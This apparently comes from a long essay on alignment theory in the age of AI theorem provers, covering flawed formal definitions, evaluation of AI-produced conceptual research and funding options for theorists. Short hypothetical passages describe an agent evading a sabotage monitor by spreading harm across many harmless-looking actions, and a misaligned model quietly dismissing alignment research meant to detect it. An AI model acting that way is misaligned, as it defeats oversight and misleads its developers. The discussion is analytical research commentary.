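A proof checker certifies that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but those may not be the ones people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

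People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again. People can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. The same post estimates that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

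Experts agreed long ago on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, whereas much of alignment theory consists of looking for the right statement. Suppose a developer asks a model to prove that a monitor catches sabotage. The model defines sabotage as a single harmful action, and its proof passes every check. The monitor could still miss an agent that spreads the harm over twenty harmless-looking actions.

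ARC's matching sampling principle has a similar trap. Without the second input that ARC gives the network, the advice could contain the answer, so the principle would be easy to prove but ARC would learn nothing about networks from the proof. A model asked only for a proof might have proved only the easy version.

But fast theorem provers should make it easier to find good statements to prove. A theorist could propose a definition in the morning, learn by lunchtime that it makes her theorem trivial, and try another in the afternoon. Without AI, she might have built on the first definition for months. This is a good reason to expect large gains from AI in alignment theory, even if people still choose the statements.

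Bad definitions can also do harm in ordinary mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI is remarkably good at proving theorems, but that a badly run effort to formalise all of mathematics would probably do lasting damage.

### Can people judge the theory that AI produces?

If models also propose the statements, developers need a way to tell good ones from bad. Carlsmith, the philosopher at Anthropic, discussed this problem in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He is most hopeful about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about its claims. People have a much weaker record of evaluating this kind of work, and in fields such as philosophy they often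 keep disagreeing.

Some alignment theory, such as proofs about debate, is easy to check. Other work is conceptual research, which is harder to check. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include the original debate proposal, work on new threat models, and work on making concepts more precise.

He also points out that people usually have good evidence that their colleagues are trying to do good research. They may have less evidence of this for a model, which might write whatever pleases its reader. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of good work to train a model on and few experts to give feedback. A developer that wanted to automate theory might therefore need theorists to help train and test the models.

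Carlsmith doubts that AI's help would enable people far from a field to judge work in it. He thinks a large team of ordinary online workers would struggle to evaluate a new paper in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. A developer's experimentalists might do much better at judging alignment theory with AI's help, because they know far more about alignment than those workers know about physics.

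Carlsmith is not pessimistic overall. He thinks it may be possible to build an AI as good at alignment research as the best people without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. AI could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate AI work, including conceptual work. If he is right, a developer should put most of its effort into automating experiments and could manage with few theorists until models can do the conceptual work reliably.

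Christiano is more worried. He thinks AI's conceptual research may stay poor because training rewards work that looks good in the short term. Human attention would then be the main limit on progress. They disagree mostly about how far success on questions with checkable answers will carry over to questions without them. The proofs of 2026 do not settle this because, as Williams notes, the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not generalise far beyond fields like mathematics and coding.

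AI developers also have a problem that drug companies and chipmakers did not. A misaligned model might be the one reading alignment theory about how to detect or restrain such models. It would find it very hard to get a false proof past several independent checkers. It could much more easily dismiss a promising paper as irrelevant, and a developer without theorists might never find out. Relatedly, Carlsmith says he is more optimistic about getting safe research from misaligned models where people can check the results by experiment or formal methods.

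### More theorists or fewer

ARC expects AI to do much of its technical work. In 2026, it advertised for an automation lead, an engineer who would build better tools and automate its research as quickly as possible. But it also planned to hire more researchers within a few months, so it apparently expects AI to make theorists more productive without yet reducing the number it needs. A developer might decide differently, since it may only want to use theory, whereas ARC exists to produce it.

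AI will also increase the amount of theory to absorb. In the example with 90% free absorption, in-house research added only 3 researcher-years. If AI helped outsiders produce ten times as much theory, or 600 researcher-years' worth, the part that still needed an expert would also be ten times as large, and in-house research would add 30 researcher-years, as it did before AI. By this reckoning, theorists become more valuable for absorption if the supply of theory grows faster than the share that needs an expert shrinks. OpenAI's 722 papers suggest that the supply can grow very quickly, though a small team would struggle to keep up with that much theory even with AI's help.

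AI systems that prove theorems seem to weaken the case for employing people to do it. A developer whose models can prove VP ≠ VNP has little reason to hire someone mainly for her skill at proofs, and more reason to hire someone who can tell whether a theorem's assumptions hold for the models it trains. One such person could now direct work that used to take a whole team.

If Cohen and Levinthal are right that people learn to judge research largely by doing it, theorists who let AI do all the proving may become worse at spotting a bad definition. Experienced theorists could probably rely on what they already know for some years, but those who start their careers now might never get enough practice.

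A developer could test whether it still needs theorists by extending the flawed-paper experiment suggested earlier. Some teams would have a theorist and some would not, and half of each group would have access to the developer's best model. The researchers would plant the flaws in the definitions and assumptions, because a proof checker would catch bad steps in the proofs. Suppose that without AI, teams with a theorist found 50% of the flaws and the others found 10%. If AI raised those figures to 75% and 70%, theorists would add little, but if it raised them to 90% and 20%, theorists would add more than they did without AI.

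Testing whether models can recognize useful theory would take longer. Models and theorists could separately predict which of this year's theory papers will change a developer's methods within two years. The papers would have to be new, because a model asked about the 2018 debate proposal has probably already read about the obfuscated arguments problem, which was found later.

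## The Alignment Project and the split between developers and outside funders

An outside funder that wants alignment theory to make AI systems safer can pay for more theory or for whatever helps developers use existing theory. The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025, has mostly paid for new research. Some of its money comes from developers that might use the results.

### What the fund pays for

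UK AISI started the Alignment Project with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that backs the fund, announced that Amazon Web Services would add up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

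The fund covers both theory and experiments. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists open questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that newcomers can quickly find their own field. The theoretical fields include computational complexity, game theory, economic theory, information theory and cryptography. Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, said in statements published by UK AISI that they value the fund's search for provable guarantees.

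Some of this work will be harder for developers to use than the rest. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They ask, among other things, what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. A developer would need someone to work out what their answers mean for its own models. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford also start from theory, but they plan to test a new training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This could make the results of training easier to predict. If the method works, a developer's experimentalists could try it without following all of the theory.

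Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. Google DeepMind is not a backer, although one of its scientists, Sydney Levine, sits on the advisory board.

The government's press release promised a second round for the summer of 2026. But UK AISI later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there. Irving and several others from the team that ran the fund left to start Resolution, which began in June according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

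### Why OpenAI pays outsiders to do theory

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argued that developers are in a unique position to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI wanted outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that might not fit any one company's plans. It wrote that developers "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many kinds of useful research.

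Comparative advantage depends on what people give up by choosing one kind of work over another. Suppose a developer's researcher can do four experiments or prove two theorems in a year, while an outsider without access to the best models can do one experiment or prove one theorem. The developer's researcher is better at both. But she gives up two experiments for each theorem she proves, while the outsider gives up only one, so the outsider should prove the theorems.

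OpenAI also argued that today's main methods may stop working as AI improves, in which case it would help to have outsiders whose ideas don't all depend on the same assumptions. This is a good reason to fund theory outside developers even if developers could do it more cheaply.

There is some evidence that outsiders can produce theory without access to frontier models. In 2026 a researcher collected 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 and used a language model to score how much each one's main result depended on such access. Of the 477 with enough evidence to score, only 13 needed a frontier model, and none of the 43 theory papers did. The share that needed one was highest, at 8.9%, for research on monitoring and controlling AI systems.

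The scores are rough. The researcher checked ten by hand and agreed exactly with five, although none of the disagreements involved the top category. The result for theory is unsurprising, since most proofs don't involve running a model. More surprisingly, about 47% of the scored safety work with authors at frontier developers could also have been done without frontier models. By OpenAI's reasoning, developers could perhaps leave much of that work to outsiders too.

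The data end in 2025, and theory may have come to depend more on frontier models since then. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came from a version of Claude that outsiders could not use. If developers' unreleased models are much better at proving theorems, developers may gain a comparative advantage in the kind of work OpenAI wants outsiders to do. Resolution expects developers to withhold some of their best models from wide release for long periods, and thinks outside groups may need strong security to get access to them.

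OpenAI's argument also concerns who should produce theory and doesn't address who can use it. If developers specialised completely in experiments, outsiders might prove more theorems, but developers might have nobody who could tell which ones mattered. OpenAI did not propose going that far, and it still employs at least one theorist.

### What the fund does about uptake

UK AISI considers whether anyone will use the research. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a proposal should be "actionable". Applicants should explain how they will share their findings or put them into practice, and consider whether the work fits the needs of industry or regulators.

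At a webinar in August 2025, someone asked how the fund would make its results practical for developers. UK AISI pointed to the same criterion in its written answer in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) and named no other measure.

The fund gives grantees more help than a typical research grant does. A UK AISI expert, called a research sponsor, spends about three weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve their proposal, and typically has monthly calls with those who win funding. Grantees must write a final report, which the fund's team reviews. They own what they produce, but the fund can use it for free and let others use it.

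A research sponsor could be a good gatekeeper for UK AISI but does not work at a developer. The fund does not require applicants to name anyone at a developer who will read the results, and a developer may never hear of a project that UK AISI's staff understand well.

UK AISI allowed each backer to score applications by its own criteria. This rule might help developers absorb outside research more than the fund intended, because a developer that scores applications has to read them. It could also let developers steer research that is supposed to be independent. OpenAI said its grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already reviewed projects that the fund could afford. That protects the fund's independence, but it may have given OpenAI's staff little reason to study the proposals.

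### One more researcher outside, or one more inside

The simplified model from earlier can help a funder choose between paying for outside theory and paying for in-house theorists. Suppose four identical developers have each produced M researcher-years of theory, and outsiders have produced 60. Each developer can use a fraction M/(M + β) of the outside theory, where β is the difficulty of learning. Assume for now that every researcher costs the same and that developers keep their own theory to themselves.

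One more year of outside research is available to all four developers, so it adds

4M/(M + β)

A year of in-house research benefits only one developer. By the formula given earlier, it adds about

1 + 60β/(M + β)²

With M = 5 and β = 20, each developer can use a fifth of the extra outside work, for a total of 0.8 researcher-years. The in-house theorist adds one researcher-year of her own and helps her employer use about 1.92 more from outside, for a total of 2.92.

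| Own research at each developer (M) | Difficulty (β) | One more outside researcher | One more in-house theorist | In-house theorist who publishes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.8 | 2.92 | 3.52 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.33 | 1.83 | 4.33 |

In-house theorists are the better choice in the first row because developers can't use most of what outsiders have already produced. In the other two rows, each developer can use at least half of any new outside work, and the outsider's advantage of reaching all four developers matters more.

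In the hard field (β = 20), the two options are equally good when each developer has done about 17 researcher-years of theory. In the easy field (β = 2), the threshold is about 6. If OpenAI has two theorists and its rivals have five each, as a generous reading of their publications might suggest, OpenAI would need almost nine years to reach 17 and the others about three and a half. OpenAI would need three years to reach 6. A funder that doesn't know β therefore can't tell from these numbers which option is better.

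The last column assumes instead that the in-house theorist publishes everything, so the other three developers can use her work as easily as an outsider's. She is then the better choice in every row, because she does all that an outsider would do and also helps her employer absorb more. In the second row, she would need to publish only a sixth of her work to match the outsider. A funder that pays for in-house theorists should therefore require publication, at least of the mathematics.

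### Would the developer have hired her anyway?

The calculation assumes that the grant creates a job that would not otherwise exist. If the developer would have hired the theorist anyway, the grant saves a rich company a salary and adds no usable theory. In the first row, the in-house theorist is worth funding only if there is at least a 27% chance (0.8 divided by 2.92) that the developer would not have hired her without the grant. The funder can't easily check this, and a developer that wants the money has a reason to say it wouldn't have hired her.

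A company that can give away $7.5 million can afford several theorists. If it has very few, it probably doesn't want more at the moment. It might then turn down a theorist offered at no cost, or accept her and assign her to other work.

But a developer may not want theorists because it lacks the absorptive capacity to see what they would add, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect. If so, a theorist provided free for a year could change the developer's mind, and it might then hire others with its own money. This is the best argument for such a subsidy, and it favours a short trial over permanent support.

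A government that pays for one more outside theorist may only be supporting someone a donor would have funded anyway. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the philanthropic funder committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its grant to Resolution is over four times what the Alignment Project has raised. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million of this is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs.

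This spending also makes in-house theorists more valuable, because it produces more theory for them to help their employers absorb. In the second row of the table, the in-house theorist draws level once outsiders have produced 80 researcher-years of theory instead of 60. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Not all of them will be theorists, but they could produce the extra 20 researcher-years fairly quickly.

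In-house and outside theorists are also unlikely to cost the same. Resolution pays more than most nonprofits and universities but does not try to match the company shares that developers offer. In the first row, a funder could pay about 3.6 times as much for an in-house theorist as for an outsider and do equally well. In the other two rows, an in-house theorist who doesn't publish is the worse choice even at the same cost.

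Experienced theorists are scarce, so paying for a job inside a developer may just move someone who was already doing theory outside. The gain in the first row would then fall from 2.92 to 2.12, and in the second row the move would do slight harm. Some funders are encouraging people to move the other way. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has launched a programme, Project Tailwind, to find and fund founders. If a theorist left a developer like the one in the first row, the developer's loss would probably exceed what everyone gained from her research outside, unless she built something much larger than her own research.

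### Fellowships and secondments

A funder could support people who might later work at developers without paying their salaries there, for example through fellowships for mathematicians who want to learn about alignment. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Some of these mathematicians may join developers and others may produce theory outside them, so the funder doesn't have to decide in advance which is more useful.

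The Alignment Project is not designed for this. UK AISI does not cover training costs because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already. It will pay PhD students for work on a project but will not fund a full four-year doctorate. This may be a missed opportunity, since Arora and colleagues found that PhD graduates led American companies to do more research, while papers alone did not.

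Some people object that fellowships will make AI more powerful. A mathematician who learns how models are trained could take a better-paid job improving them, and the funder could not stop her. This is a serious risk, but leading mathematicians can already join developers without a fellowship. Outside grants carry a similar risk. According to UK AISI, Silverstein and Ganguli's project will test whether a change to the design of transformers speeds up training and improves performance. A funder worried about capabilities should look at what each project could lead to, wherever the researcher works.

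In a secondment, an outside theorist works at a developer for a fixed period while the funder pays her. She can learn how the developer trains its models and show its staff which assumptions in a theorem matter to them. Very short visits would waste much of her time. If she takes two months to settle in at each company, a year at one developer leaves ten useful months, while splitting the year equally among four developers leaves only four useful months in total.

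When a visiting theorist goes home, much of what she knows leaves with her. It might be better for a developer's engineer to spend six months with a theory group and then return. The developer could keep paying the engineer's salary while the funder paid for hosting and teaching him, which would be a much smaller subsidy. If a developer refused to spare anyone, that would show it had little interest in the knowledge.

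A secondment could also reduce an outsider's independence. She may have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and she may hesitate to criticise a company that could later employ her. Resolution's founders stayed outside developers partly because their research might show that alignment is very difficult. In that case, they wrote, "it is easier to be loud from the outside".

Similar conflicts can affect the people who run public funding bodies. In September 2026, Matt Clifford resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's backers, over a role at Anthropic. A select committee chair said that questions remained about conflicts of interest (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). There is no sign that this affected the fund's grants. But a funder that pays for secondments should publish the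 terms and not ask former secondees to judge the safety claims of the companies that hosted them.

### Paying people to explain existing theory

A funder could instead pay someone to make existing theory easier to learn, for example by rewriting a proof for people who train models, explaining how to check its assumptions, or turning the theorem into working code. This would lower β for every developer.

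With M = 5 and β = 20, each developer can use 12 researcher-years of outside theory. Lowering β to 19 raises this to 12.5, a gain of 2 researcher-years across the four developers, compared with 0.8 from an outside theorist and 2.92 from an in-house one. To match the in-house theorist, a year of explanation would have to make outside theory about 7% easier to learn, reducing β to 18.6.

Nobody knows whether a year's work could do that. It would probably be easiest where the goal is concrete, as in ARC's estimation contest, and much harder where the theorists disagree about what their plan is.

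The Alignment Project would probably have rejected a proposal only to explain existing work. UK AISI required applications to meet all five of its criteria, including innovation, which meant going beyond incremental improvements to existing work. It did accept code as an output, so a researcher with a new result could have included a usable version of it. The institute could easily change the rule for later grants.

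Funding a writer to explain alignment problems to developers avoids most of the objections to putting theorists inside those companies. Every developer benefits equally, so the funder isn't favouring one company, and the writer can stay independent. But developers still have to read the work, and a team that trains models may ignore even a very clear account of a problem it doesn't think it has.

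### Grants with a named reader

A funder could also ask a developer to name an employee to follow each project. The employee might talk to the researchers once a month and, when the project ends, write a page on whether its assumptions hold for the company's models. If some details were secret, the employee could at least say which assumptions looked wrong.

This would take little of a developer's time. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind divided the Alignment Project's 60 projects equally, each would have 20. At four hours a month per project, each developer would spend 80 hours a month, or about half of one person's working time. The work would have to be split among several people, because nobody could judge complexity theory, economics and cognitive science equally well. Developers that already give the fund money would find it awkward not to provide a few readers as well.

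A strict requirement would effectively let developers veto projects. Suppose a theorist wants to prove that no amount of extra data can make a popular training method safe. Every company that uses the method might decline to provide a reader, and the project would then get no money. The requirement could also favour work that helps with next year's models over the less predictable ideas that OpenAI said it wanted outsiders to explore.

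The funder could avoid this by choosing its projects first and then looking for readers, without penalizing projects that don't find one. If no developer could find anyone able to read a project that independent experts had rated highly, the funder would have a sign of lockout. If a competent reader turned a project down and explained why it was irrelevant, the researchers could respond or change their plans.

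### Theorists who work for governments

Governments need absorptive capacity too if they want to judge what developers claim about their own systems. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because it trained the model with prover-estimator debate. An official who knows only that debate has a mathematical guarantee might accept this. A theorist would ask whether the developer had any evidence for the stability assumptions behind that guarantee, and whether anyone had tried the method on arguments long enough to hide a flaw.

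A government theorist can do this even if the company hires no one and receives no subsidy. She may also give the company a reason to hire its own theorists, since it will need someone who can answer her questions. The pressure to hire will be weak if she can only offer advice, but strong if the government can delay a release. Her work could also benefit people who never buy the developer's products, which is a good reason for taxpayers to fund it.

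UK AISI has built up some of this capacity. It says it has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Grants*, it also told applicants to another programme, the Challenge Fund, that their findings could feed into its tests of AI models and its policy advice. A project can therefore be useful to the government even if no developer reads it.

Irving's *Reflections on AISI* gives some idea of what a theorist in government does. At first, about 80% of his advisory work at the institute was on safety cases and 20% was on broader questions. By the end, alignment took up about 20%, and he spent the rest advising most of the institute's research teams on subjects from statistics to how AI might develop. This is close to what Cohen and Levinthal meant by a gatekeeper, though it may have left him less time for theory.

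Government theorists also depend on the companies whose claims they judge. UK AISI tells potential recruits that its staff get priority access to top models, which developers would presumably have to grant. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. These ties help its staff understand how developers work, but a government that relied on a company's goodwill might hesitate to publish a damaging assessment of it. A legal right to test models would protect the institute better than avoiding close ties with developers, because without those ties its staff would learn much less.

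A bigger problem may be keeping the expertise. Irving left in 2026 with other members of the alignment team. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI and technology, became director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time job at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

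These departures could affect the Alignment Project directly. UK AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so some from the first round will probably finish in 2027 or 2028. Their final reports will go to a team that has lost Irving and several of his colleagues. Unless UK AISI has replaced them with people who know the same theory, it may have trouble judging the research it paid for.
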